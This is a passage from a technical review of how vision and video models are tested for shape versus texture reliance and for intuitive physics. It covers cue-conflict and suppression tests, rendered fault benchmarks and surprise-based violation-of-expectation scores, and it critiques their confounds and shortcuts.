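Burgert and colleagues suggest instead measuring feature reliance, which is how much accuracy a model loses when one kind of visual information is suppressed. A model can prefer one cue when two conflict without relying on it. For example, a model that recognises tigers equally well by their stripes or their outline might classify by stripes when the two conflict, but it would lose no accuracy if only the stripes were removed.

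Researchers altered 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in four ways. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, they did the same with 36 tiles. To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which blurs fine patterns but is designed to keep strong edges sharp. To remove colour, they turned the photographs grey.

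Twenty people also took the test. Each saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose from a list of written category names, not icons. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that people and models kept:

| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture blurred | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
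| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% when the image was cut into 36 tiles and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape. Better training reduced their reliance on local shape without changing the network's design.

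The comparison with people supports this conclusion less. Blurring the texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues contrasted networks with people, and that difference still holds.

### How well does suppression work?

One problem with Burgert and colleagues' method is that it removed more shape than texture. They measured texture by fine contrast and shape by the similarity of edges. By these measures, the blur left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left only 18% of the shape. It is no surprise that the shuffling did more harm, and the figures of 80% and 28% don't show how much the model depends on each cue. Comparing different models on the same altered images is safer.

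Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied narrow strips along the tile borders of a shuffled image and laid them over the original. The result has the grid lines, but everything else is in the right place. The share of accuracy that the models kept was:

| Model | Grid | Grid lines only | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
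| ResNet-50, basic training | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the drop, but the lines still had a large effect. With the finer grid, they lowered the basic ResNet-50's score by 46 points, compared with 93 for shuffling. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, the drops were 45 and 66 points. ConvNeXtV2 was the only network that the lines barely affected. The lines also interrupt some outlines, so part of their effect may be due to lost shape. The researchers did not run this check on the 36-tile grid that they used to compare networks with people.

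Another concern is that most of the photographs were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably show typical objects with several clear cues, so a model can recognise them without one of those cues. When the researchers used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, blurring the texture left an average of 62% of the accuracy instead of 80%, and shuffling left 24%. The larger set also requires finer distinctions, such as between dog breeds, where the coat may be important. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than blurring in 88% of the classes.

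The cues a network relies on also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial images, blurring the texture reduced performance much more than it did for everyday photographs. Relying on texture is therefore not a fault in itself, and it makes sense here because a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline. In medical images, colour was often the most important cue.

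### Testing each cue separately

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can't show how well a model uses either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, and another that names them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first rarely recognises either cue.

An alternative, REFINED-BIAS, tests shape and texture on separate images. It covers ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry and the cheetah. For shape, a program turns photographs into white outlines on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

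A model's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right class among the model's answers. If the right class comes first, second and tenth in three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Unlike plain accuracy, this gives some credit for a near miss. Here are three versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
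|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| With stylised images added | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

By this measure, the standard network recognises shape and texture about equally well. Adversarial training, in the last row, teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it. This training more than tripled the shape bias but made the network worse at recognising shapes. A developer who looked only at shape bias would have thought that the network had learned to use shape.

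Compressing a network by storing its numbers less precisely has a similar effect. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision, shape bias rose while accuracy and both sensitivities fell.

The new test has weaknesses too. To validate it, Kim and colleagues checked whether it found a stronger preference for shape in networks trained in ways they expected to increase that preference. But if one of those training methods doesn't increase it, a correct test would appear to fail. Two of the groups contained only three networks each. When the researchers used less distinctive categories, none of the expected increases was statistically significant, so the results may depend on choosing objects with an unusually distinctive shape or texture.

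Unlike the original test, REFINED-BIAS measures whether a model can recognise an hourglass by its outline and a cheetah by its spots. It doesn't show which cue the model would rely on for an hourglass painted with spots. Testing that still requires images in which the cues conflict.

### Recognising the whole object

A model could recognise a white outline from one small part, such as the tip of an ear. Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams to test whether models use the arrangement of the whole object. Each anagram is a set of 16 square pieces that can be arranged into two different pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a model can't tell the animals apart from the pieces alone.

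The researchers made these pictures with a diffusion model. At each step, the model predicts how to remove noise from the picture to make it look more like a wolf, and from the rearranged picture to make it look more like an elephant. The program moves the pieces of the second prediction back into place and adds the two predictions together. After many steps, the picture looks like a wolf in its original arrangement and an elephant when rearranged.

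There are 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a model gets a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. Guessing would give (1/9)², or 1.2%. Some of the scores were:

| Model | Both pictures right |
|---|---|
| BagNets (three versions) | 1.4 to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 23.6% |
| DINOv2, base version | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, base version | 77.8% |

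The best models came close to the human score. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. SigLIP and the ViT have about the same accuracy on ImageNet (75% and 76%), so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference in their scores. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly improved this score.

BagNets are networks that can only use small patches of an image, at most 33 pixels wide. Doshi and colleagues included them to check whether a model could solve the puzzle from the joins between pieces. The BagNets scored near chance, which suggests that the finest details of the joins aren't enough to solve it. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so this result doesn't rule out a strategy based on two or three neighbouring pieces.

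The evidence for DINOv2 is more direct. The model divides a picture into a grid of small squares and exchanges information between them. Its score fell sharply when each square could use information only from squares one or two steps away, most of all when this limit was applied in the middle layers. Blocking the nearby squares instead made little difference.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The anagrams look like paintings, and the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. If it recognised 41% of the individual pictures and its successes were independent, it would get both right in 0.41² = 17% of the pairs, which is its actual score. So the style may partly explain its low score. DINOv2 and SigLIP were trained on much larger and more varied collections, which could have helped them. There are only 72 pairs, so each one changes the score by 1.4 points.

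Doshi and colleagues did find another sign that ResNet-50 depends on the pieces. Its last layer represented two different animals more similarly when they were made from the same pieces. In EVA-CLIP, one of the best models, this effect had disappeared by the last layer, where pictures of the same animal had the most similar representations.

### Training on a baby's view of the world

Newborns' vision is blurred and washed-out, and it sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development when training a network. They combined decades of measurements of how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from birth to age 25. They trained the network on blurred, faded images at first, then on clearer ones, with each pass through the data representing about two months of age.

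A ResNet-50 given ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the developmental training that favoured accuracy raised the shape bias to 70% and the accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a version that favoured shape reached 90%, which is within the human range. Lu and colleagues chose these versions after comparing many settings by shape bias and accuracy on a smaller dataset, so they were partly selecting for a high score on this test. But the scores stayed high with other training data and network designs.

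Surprisingly, training with reduced contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. A likely reason is that weak contrast removes faint surface patterns but leaves the strong edges that outline an object. Image order also mattered, since showing the same mixture of clear and degraded images in random order produced a lower shape bias.

Lu and colleagues report that the balanced version gave more shape answers as training went on, so its high ratio can't be due only to the network becoming bad at recognising texture. They also tested the networks on scenes whose contents form a hidden abstract shape. The version that favoured shape identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the images, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. The version that favoured accuracy identified it in only 16.4%, despite a shape bias of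 70%, so a large gain in shape bias doesn't guarantee an equally large gain on other tasks.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, raised shape bias by using an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures and so picks up edges better than surfaces. They trained a network on these recordings and used it as the teacher for a student network that sees ordinary photographs. The student's shape bias moved towards the human range, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell by about four points. Shuffling image tiles also harmed its performance more than that of an ordinary network. The conflict test and the suppression test agree here, although Kihara and colleagues treat them as complementary because the first measures preference and the second measures reliance.

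### Larger and newer models

The claim that networks rely on texture came from studies of ImageNet classifiers, and it fits many newer models less well. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, CLIP was the closest to people of the twelve models. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. But two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference on the original cue-conflict images.

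Training on captions may make models rely more on shape, because captions describe what a thing is rather than what its surface looks like. Comparing CLIP and SigLIP with ImageNet classifiers can't establish this, because CLIP and SigLIP also learned from far more images, and DINOv2 did well without any captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Models guided by language during training gave more shape answers than standard models on a small cue-conflict set. But that set combines one object's shape with another's texture, so it may share some of the problems of the original cue-conflict images.

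Chatbots that accept images can miss shapes hidden in a scene. On Lu and colleagues' images, GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, even though the prompt told them to look for one. All three scored below the much smaller network that had learned from a baby's view. These models are now old, so the results may not apply to their successors. The task also differs from recognising a cat with a strange skin, because the name of the scene is a reasonable description of the picture.

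### What a renderer could settle

A renderer could remove several of these problems at once. It can confine a texture to the object, leave the background alone and keep the outline the same to the pixel. The tester can also adjust the scale of the pattern until people recognise the elephant skin as often as they recognise the mug. A fuller version of the 3DB experiment could then use four images:

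1. The mug with its own glaze.
2. The mug in plain grey.
3. A flat slab covered in elephant skin.
4. The mug covered in elephant skin.

The grey mug would show whether the model can recognise an object from its shape alone, and the slab whether it can do so from texture alone. If it can do both, its answer to the last image is a choice between two cues it can use. The difference in accuracy between the first two images, over many objects, would show how much the model relies on the normal surface. Researchers currently measure these things on unrelated sets of images, so the results are hard to compare.

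Even with a renderer, it would be unclear what counts as texture. A material map is an image that the program wraps around an object, but what a viewer sees also depends on distance, light and the surface underneath. From far enough away, a zebra's stripes blur into grey. On a mug, stripes curve with the surface and so reveal its shape, but they can also hide the rim or the place where the handle joins. Changing the material therefore changes some of the information about shape, even if the outline stays the same.

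Fine relief, such as the wrinkles in an elephant's skin or the dimples on a golf ball, is even harder to classify as shape or texture. An artist can build this relief into the mesh, or leave the mesh smooth and use a material setting that shades it as if the relief were there. Suppose a classifier recognises a golf ball only when it has dimples. A tester who put the dimples in the mesh would report that the classifier relies on shape, and one who put them in the material would report that it relies on texture, even if the two images looked almost identical.

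## Do models judge physics or traces of how an image was made?

In some tests, a vision model has to decide whether a scene is physically possible. For example, a mug might cast no shadow, or a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. Nobody can photograph such scenes, so testers have to make them, which can leave traces in the image. If a tester erases the mug's shadow, the table may look slightly too smooth where the shadow was. A model that detects the smooth patch can give the right answer without using any knowledge of shadows. The patch is a shortcut, as grass is when a model uses it to recognize a cow, but the grass is part of the scene and the patch comes from the editing.

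### Ten ways to break a rendered scene

In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge physics or traces of how an image was made. They used Mitsuba to render 500 families of simple indoor scenes, each with one correct image and ten faulty ones, for a total of 5,500 images. Four of the faults involve shadows: a shadow that points the wrong way, a shadow that doesn't match the light on the object, a missing shadow, and a missing contact shadow (the dark line where an object touches the floor). In three others, a mirror leaves out an object, shows it at the wrong angle, or shows a different object. The remaining three are a misplaced highlight, a floating object, and a far object that covers a near one.

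The researchers created some of the faults by changing the scene before rendering it, for instance by lifting an object off the floor. They created others by combining renders, for instance by copying in a shadow from a second render with the lamp in a different place.

The researchers tested three vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. Each had to decide whether an image was faulty, name the fault, draw a box around the affected region and explain the problem. Without training, LLaVA recognised only 2% of the correct images as correct, so they trained all three models on 300 of the families.

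The main score is the category F1. For each of the 11 labels (ten faults and "clean"), it combines precision, the share of images given the label that deserve it, with recall, the share of images deserving the label that get it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The category F1 is the average over the labels. On new scenes of the same kind, the trained models scored between 64.0% and 67.8%.

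LLaVA also took two harder tests. In one, the object shapes, materials and lighting were new, but the researchers made the faults in the same way as in training. In the other, the scenes looked like the training scenes, but the researchers made each fault by a method that the model had not seen. Each test used 50 new families. LLaVA's scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Faulty or not (F1) | Category F1 | Overlap of boxes | Correct explanations |
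|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 94.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| New appearance | 86.7 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 68.3 |
| New construction | 77.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| People, on 220 standard images | 96.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 91.0 |

### Changing how the fault was made

The construction test is the most informative of the three. Suppose the training images contain wrong shadows copied from another render, and copying leaves a faint edge. A model that detects this edge will still do well in the appearance test, because new objects and new lamps don't remove it. If the researchers instead produce the wrong shadow by changing the lighting geometry, the edge is gone. A model that relies on the edge should then fail, while one that compares the shadow with the light should still recognise the fault.

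LLaVA's category F1 fell by 23.2 points in this test, about twice as much as with new appearances. The 95% intervals extend at most 2.6 points either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

Results by category from an earlier trial also suggest that LLaVA relied on traces of how the images were made. It found 98% of the missing contact shadows but only 39% of the missing reflections, although a whole object missing from a mirror should be easier to see than a missing dark line. Esfahani and colleagues warn that removing a contact shadow can leave a bright rim, and a model that detected the rim would produce this pattern.

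But traces may not account for all of the 23-point drop. The new constructions may be harder to see. The researchers matched them to the old ones by the size of the affected region and the strength of the effect, but people took only the standard test, so nobody knows whether their scores would also fall on the new constructions. The model may also have learned a real but overly narrow rule about shadows, because it saw only one version of each fault in training. A small part of the drop comes from answers in the wrong format, which rose from 2.7% to 7.6%.

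The labels are also a problem, because two of them can describe the same image. The researchers define a wrong shadow direction as a changed shadow with the object's shading left alone, and a mismatch between shadow and light as shading from one lamp setting combined with a shadow from another. When an image fits both definitions, only the way it was made determines its label. Deciding only whether an image is faulty avoids this problem, but F1 on that task still fell by 16.9 points.

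The researchers also report that LLaVA confused impossible overlaps with floating objects in the earlier trial, but their figures don't fit this. If LLaVA had labelled all 150 impossible overlaps as floating, its F1 score for "floating" would have been about 0.66, not the reported 0.997.

Another control would be to cut out a correct shadow and paste it back in the same place. The image would then have traces of editing but no physical fault, so a model that calls it faulty must be using the traces. Prabhu and colleagues ran a similar check by passing photographs through their editor without changing the caption. The scored images in this benchmark include no such edits.

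These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is the only one of the three with published results for the two harder tests. Its visual encoder, a version of CLIP, stayed frozen, so training could only change how the language part used the encoder's output. If the encoder drops a detail such as the exact angle of a shadow, this training cannot recover it. A stronger model might pass the construction test, or it might be better at finding the traces. It would be fairest to test such a model without training it on these images, so that it has no chance to learn what Mitsuba composites look like.

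The trained LLaVA also did poorly on edited images from PICABench, an outside benchmark, answering 38.6% of the questions correctly. Training on 20,000 examples of such edits raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

### Scoring surprise

A still image of an impossible scene has to show what is wrong. In a video, the tester can hide the impossible moment behind a screen in the scene, so that every frame looks normal and only the sequence is wrong. This leaves fewer traces of how the images were made for a model to detect.

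The usual test with videos, called a violation-of-expectation test, comes from research on infants. A five-month-old can't say whether an event is possible, so a psychologist shows the infant two matched events, one of them impossible, and measures how long the infant looks at each. For a world model, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how this works for V-JEPA. This Meta model learned from ordinary videos by filling in hidden parts. It predicts an internal representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. The steps are:

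1. The model receives the first few frames of a short window, called the context.
2. It predicts the representation of the remaining frames.
3. An encoder turns the real frames into the same kind of representation.
4. The program calculates the surprise as the average absolute difference between the two:

S = mean |predicted representation − actual representation|

5. The window moves forward by two frames, and the program repeats these steps. The video's score is the average or the maximum of all the values of S.

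"Surprise" here means only that the prediction was wrong, so a flag flapping in the wind may produce a high score because its folds are hard to predict. Matched pairs are meant to correct for this. If two videos show the same room, objects and camera, the scene's difficulty should affect both scores equally, and subtracting one from the other should remove it.

In videos testing whether a model expects hidden objects to continue to exist, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The average difference between the two videos in a pair was 0.008, while the scores of different possible videos had a standard deviation of about 0.016. An impossible video would therefore often get a lower surprise score than an unrelated possible one.

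A simple pair still leaves one difference, the ending. A ball that stops may be harder to predict than one that keeps rolling, whether or not the stop is possible. A set of four videos can remove this difference too. The same two endings appear in two scenes, and each ending is possible in one scene and impossible in the other. If a video's error is the sum of a part A for the scene, a part B for the ending, and an extra amount P when the event is impossible, then the differences between impossible and possible videos are:

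Scene 1: (A₁ + B₂ + P) − (A₁ + B₁) = P + (B₂ − B₁)

Scene 2: (A₂ + B₁ + P) − (A₂ + B₂) = P − (B₂ − B₁)

The average of the two is P, the quantity the tester wants to measure. A model that responds only to the ending gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. A model with a small positive P also scores 50% if the endings differ in difficulty by more than P, so a score of 50% doesn't prove that P is zero. The average difference is therefore worth reporting along with the share of pairs that the model gets right.

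### V-JEPA's results

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three video datasets that were not in its training data. It picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, which contains simple simulated scenes, 66% from GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% from InfLevel-lab, which contains real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were asked to pick the impossible video from each pair, also did little better.

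The untrained networks are an important control. They have learned nothing about physics, so if they score above 50%, the videos must differ in some other way that affects the scores. The researchers compared 20 of them with five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA. These are some of the average scores:

| Videos | What the pair tests | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects still exist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
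| IntPhys | Objects don't jump from place to place | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| GRASP | Hidden objects still exist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Hidden objects still exist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

GRASP's videos weren't designed as pairs, and the researchers found that untrained networks could use irrelevant differences between them. The choice of context length may also explain part of the excess over 50%, because the researchers used the length that gave the best score for each property, which favours lucky results. But using one short context throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

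The IntPhys result is the most convincing. Its videos come in crossed sets of four, its pairs match pixel by pixel, and untrained networks score close to 50%. A model that simply preferred one ending couldn't score 98%. However, the evidence covers only 60 pairs for each of three properties, all in plain scenes.

V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks, within the margin of error, at recognising that solid objects can't pass through each other, that a struck object should move, or that objects keep their colour. It processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and some of the InfLevel-lab tests depend on an earlier clip that introduces the objects. Those failures may be due as much to missing information as to a lack of physics knowledge.

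### A harder test in Unreal Engine

The scenes in *IntPhys* were simple enough for V-JEPA to get almost everything right. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version made in Unreal Engine, with realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Its 1,416 videos come in crossed sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. Rolling straight on is normal on the clear path but impossible on the path with the brick.

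Every test involves something passing out of view, either behind another object or because the camera turns away. People rated each video from 1 to 4 for plausibility after watching ten normal ones, and the researchers took the majority view of three raters. For the models, they tried various settings and reported the best result on the main set. The scores were:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
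|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2 got 291 of the main set's 506 pairs right, 38 more than expected from guessing. With that many pairs, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% most of the time. V-JEPA 2 is therefore probably above chance, but V-JEPA may not be, especially since these scores are the best of several runs.

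V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys but 54% on IntPhys 2, where objects stay out of sight for longer. A model whose input covers only a few seconds may no longer have the frame in which the object disappeared, so IntPhys 2 tests memory as well as physical knowledge. The lower score therefore doesn't show that V-JEPA's success on IntPhys was an artefact. Making the same videos with shorter and longer gaps would help separate the effects of memory and physical knowledge.

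Later scores on IntPhys 2 are similar. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50%, and three other models scored between 52% and 54%. V-JEPA 2, one of those three, scored 52% here but 57.5% in the original study, so settings may matter as much as the choice of model. In the examples they plotted, surprise rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible videos, so a little noise could change which video had the higher average.

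*PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses probability instead of prediction error to choose between two videos. Its model converts each video into 256 symbols that describe how the scene changes, then picks the video whose symbols it rates as more probable. The model scored 56.3%, the highest figure in the paper's comparison, but the comparison leaves out V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. The test has too few pairs to distinguish these two scores.

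None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, and the few newer results are single cases. *PhyGround* (2026) compares how people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more recent than the models above, rate generated videos. In one video, two steel balls collided and came to rest. People rated the collision 4.7 out of 5 for realism, while Gemini rated it 1. In another, Gemini gave full marks to a fall that people considered badly wrong. These examples show that the errors still occur, but they are too few to show how often.

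### Answering from expectation

Video-language models can also fail by describing what usually happens rather than what the video shows. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball that rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them. VideoLLaMA3 described a collision, although it could identify the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame.

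The researchers built pairs of videos. In each pair, either the expected event happens in only one video, or the second video breaks a physical law. A model gets credit only if it judges both videos correctly, so guessing gives 25%. On 168 pairs, GPT-4o scored 31% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a benchmark with a similar rule, in which the same question has opposite answers for two nearly identical videos.

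VideoLLaMA3's score rose from 14% to 42% after it was trained on other pairs of this kind. The ordinary videos were mostly existing footage, while the researchers made the matching ones by reordering frames, erasing objects or using a video generator. The gain is therefore harder to interpret than the low scores, because the model could have learned to recognise the editing, as LLaVA may have done with Mitsuba's renders. However, experts checked the videos for unintended cues, and Zhao and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to IntPhys 2, whose videos come from a different program. At least some of the gain probably didn't depend on traces of editing.

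### Where the surprise occurs

If a model's surprise reflects a physical violation, it should be highest where and when the violation happens. An average over the whole video can't show where or when surprise was highest. For example, a ball may vanish in one corner while the model makes larger prediction errors on the wallpaper.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) measured surprise locally. For each pair of videos, they found the first frame in which the relevant object differs and marked the area of the difference in that frame and each later one. They then subtracted the possible video's prediction error from the impossible video's, once over the whole picture and once over the marked area. A positive result counts as a correct answer.

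They applied both measures to 150 pairs from a collection called Physical Concepts, using a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on videos from infants' head cameras:

| | Correct in the marked area | Wrong in the marked area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The marked-area and whole-picture measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one pair, the gap was 0.069 in the marked area but −0.017 over the whole picture, so errors elsewhere hid a correct local response. In another, the gap was −0.032 in the marked area but slightly positive overall. Under the usual whole-picture score, the model would have counted as detecting the violation, even though its error at the violation was lower for the impossible video.

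This model was right on only 44% of the pairs by the first measure and 47% by the second, so much of the disagreement may be noise. The comparison is more informative for models with higher scores. On pairs in which an object jumps from one place to another, the model that Su and colleagues trained scored about 80% over the whole picture but only 54% in the marked area, so most of its apparent success came from outside that area. On the same pairs, the original large V-JEPA scored about 68% over the whole picture and 73% in the marked area, which is better evidence that it responded to the jump itself.

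Agreement between the two measures isn't a sign of physical knowledge either, since it was about 89% before training, fell to 59% during training, and returned to 89% by the end.

A local score can also be misleading. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had larger errors for the possible video at the location of the violation. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video may have contained a moving object there while the impossible one did not, and movement is hard to predict. Scoring only that location excludes the wallpaper, but a moving ball is still harder to predict than an empty floor.

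### A ball above a platform or a gap

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether a model's surprise tracks physical possibility or the movement itself. They used Kubric, a program that simulates and renders scenes, to drop a ball above either a solid platform or one with a gap. In each scene the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the solid platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of falling. They made 256 versions with different balls and cameras.

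V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 frames and predicted the other 36. Those 12 frames are the same for both endings in a scene, so its prediction is the same too, and only the real outcome differs. The average results were:

| | Possible ending | Impossible ending | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | stops | falls through | −0.0067 |
| Gap | falls | stops in mid-air | +0.0069 |

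In both scenes, the error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell. The formulas for crossed pairs separate the effect of impossibility, P, from the effect of stopping instead of falling. Half the sum of the last column gives P, which is about 0.0001, and half the difference gives the effect of stopping, which is about 0.0068. The effect of stopping is nearly 80 times as large, and P is too small to distinguish from zero. A tester who had rendered only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 was responding to the impossibility of a ball stopping in mid-air.

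The researchers also used 24 other versions of the scene to set a threshold of surprise above which a video would be classified as impossible. They then tested the threshold on the 256 versions. It was right 80.7% of the time over the gap and 27.1% on the solid platform, or 53.9% overall. It classified every normal landing on the solid platform as impossible.

The ball test uses only one kind of scene, which tests solidity and support. The first V-JEPA was already weak on solidity, so the result doesn't contradict its success with hidden objects in IntPhys. The result also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 has no physical knowledge. A simple classifier trained on its internal representations of IntPhys 2 videos distinguished possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time. The same method gave 49.2% for a model trained on pixels and 50.0% for simple colour and motion statistics. V-JEPA 2's representations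 therefore contain a little information about physical possibility, even though its prediction error in the ball test doesn't reflect it.

Appearance also affected the error in other checks. The researchers tested a smaller V-JEPA 2 on 192 simulated videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed by water. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error slightly, although the physics was unchanged. Repeating a single frame throughout usually raised it. The colour test gives clearer evidence, because a frozen frame may show an object hanging in mid-air, which is arguably impossible. In both tests, the encoder processed the whole clip before the model made its prediction, so neither tests forecasting alone.

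Hristov and colleagues found a stronger effect of colour in DINO-WM, a model that predicts the result of an action. In a simple block-pushing simulation, giving the model the opposite of the real action raised its error by 0.003, while changing the colours raised it by 0.050. But the colours changed suddenly in the frame the model had to predict, and objects don't normally change colour by themselves, so part of that increase is reasonable.

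### What a pair has to control

A renderer can remove most of these alternatives, but only if the tester plans for them. Before higher surprise for impossible videos counts as evidence of physical knowledge, the videos should meet five conditions:

1. The two videos are identical up to the event, including the random grain of the renderer and the compression of the file.
2. Each ending appears equally often as a possible and an impossible event, and the tester reports the results for each scene separately. In the ball test, the average over the two scenes hides two large and opposite effects.
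3. The tester makes both videos in the same way. If one contains an edit, the other should contain a harmless edit of the same size. Rendering one event several times, as Bordes and colleagues did for five scenes, shows how much surprise varies when only details such as the clouds change.
4. The evidence is visible to people and fits within the number of frames that the model can process.
5. Untrained networks score about 50%, and the tester chooses settings such as the context length on other videos.

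Even then, the model may respond to what is unusual instead of what is impossible. A ball sinking through a solid platform breaks a physical law, but the model has almost certainly never seen one do so either. A coin landing on its edge is also unusual but breaks no law. The test therefore needs a third kind of video, showing events that are rare but possible, like the ball that misses the dominoes. If the model's surprise is just as high for these videos, that surprise reflects how familiar the event is.

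The simulator can also use unfamiliar physical laws. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) describes tests that vary the simulated physics as well as the picture, to separate a model's prior knowledge from what it can observe. In *FoLaSim*, Gu and Yan (2026) build machines that look different but respond to forces in the same way, and others that look the same but respond differently. Testers can use these pairs to check whether a model bases its expectations on the physical law or on the machine's appearance.

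## Do world models' predictions change when the physics of a scene changes?

When a world model generates video from a starting frame, a tester can watch its prediction instead of calculating a surprise score. But a convincing video is weak evidence that the model has inferred the physics. Suppose one picture shows a box sitting safely near the edge of a desk, and another shows the same box a little further out, where it will tip over. A model that makes the box fall both times is wrong about the first picture, but either video may look believable on its own. The mistake becomes obvious only when a viewer compares the two starting frames and their videos side by side.

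### A box at the edge of a desk

For *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 300 matched pairs of starting frames in which a small change to the scene reverses the outcome. Half of the pairs come from ten tasks built in MuJoCo, a physics engine, such as predicting whether a ball will fit through a pipe or whether a block will slide down a slope. The other half come from 15 tasks with real or realistic pictures, such as a ring toss and a row of dominoes.

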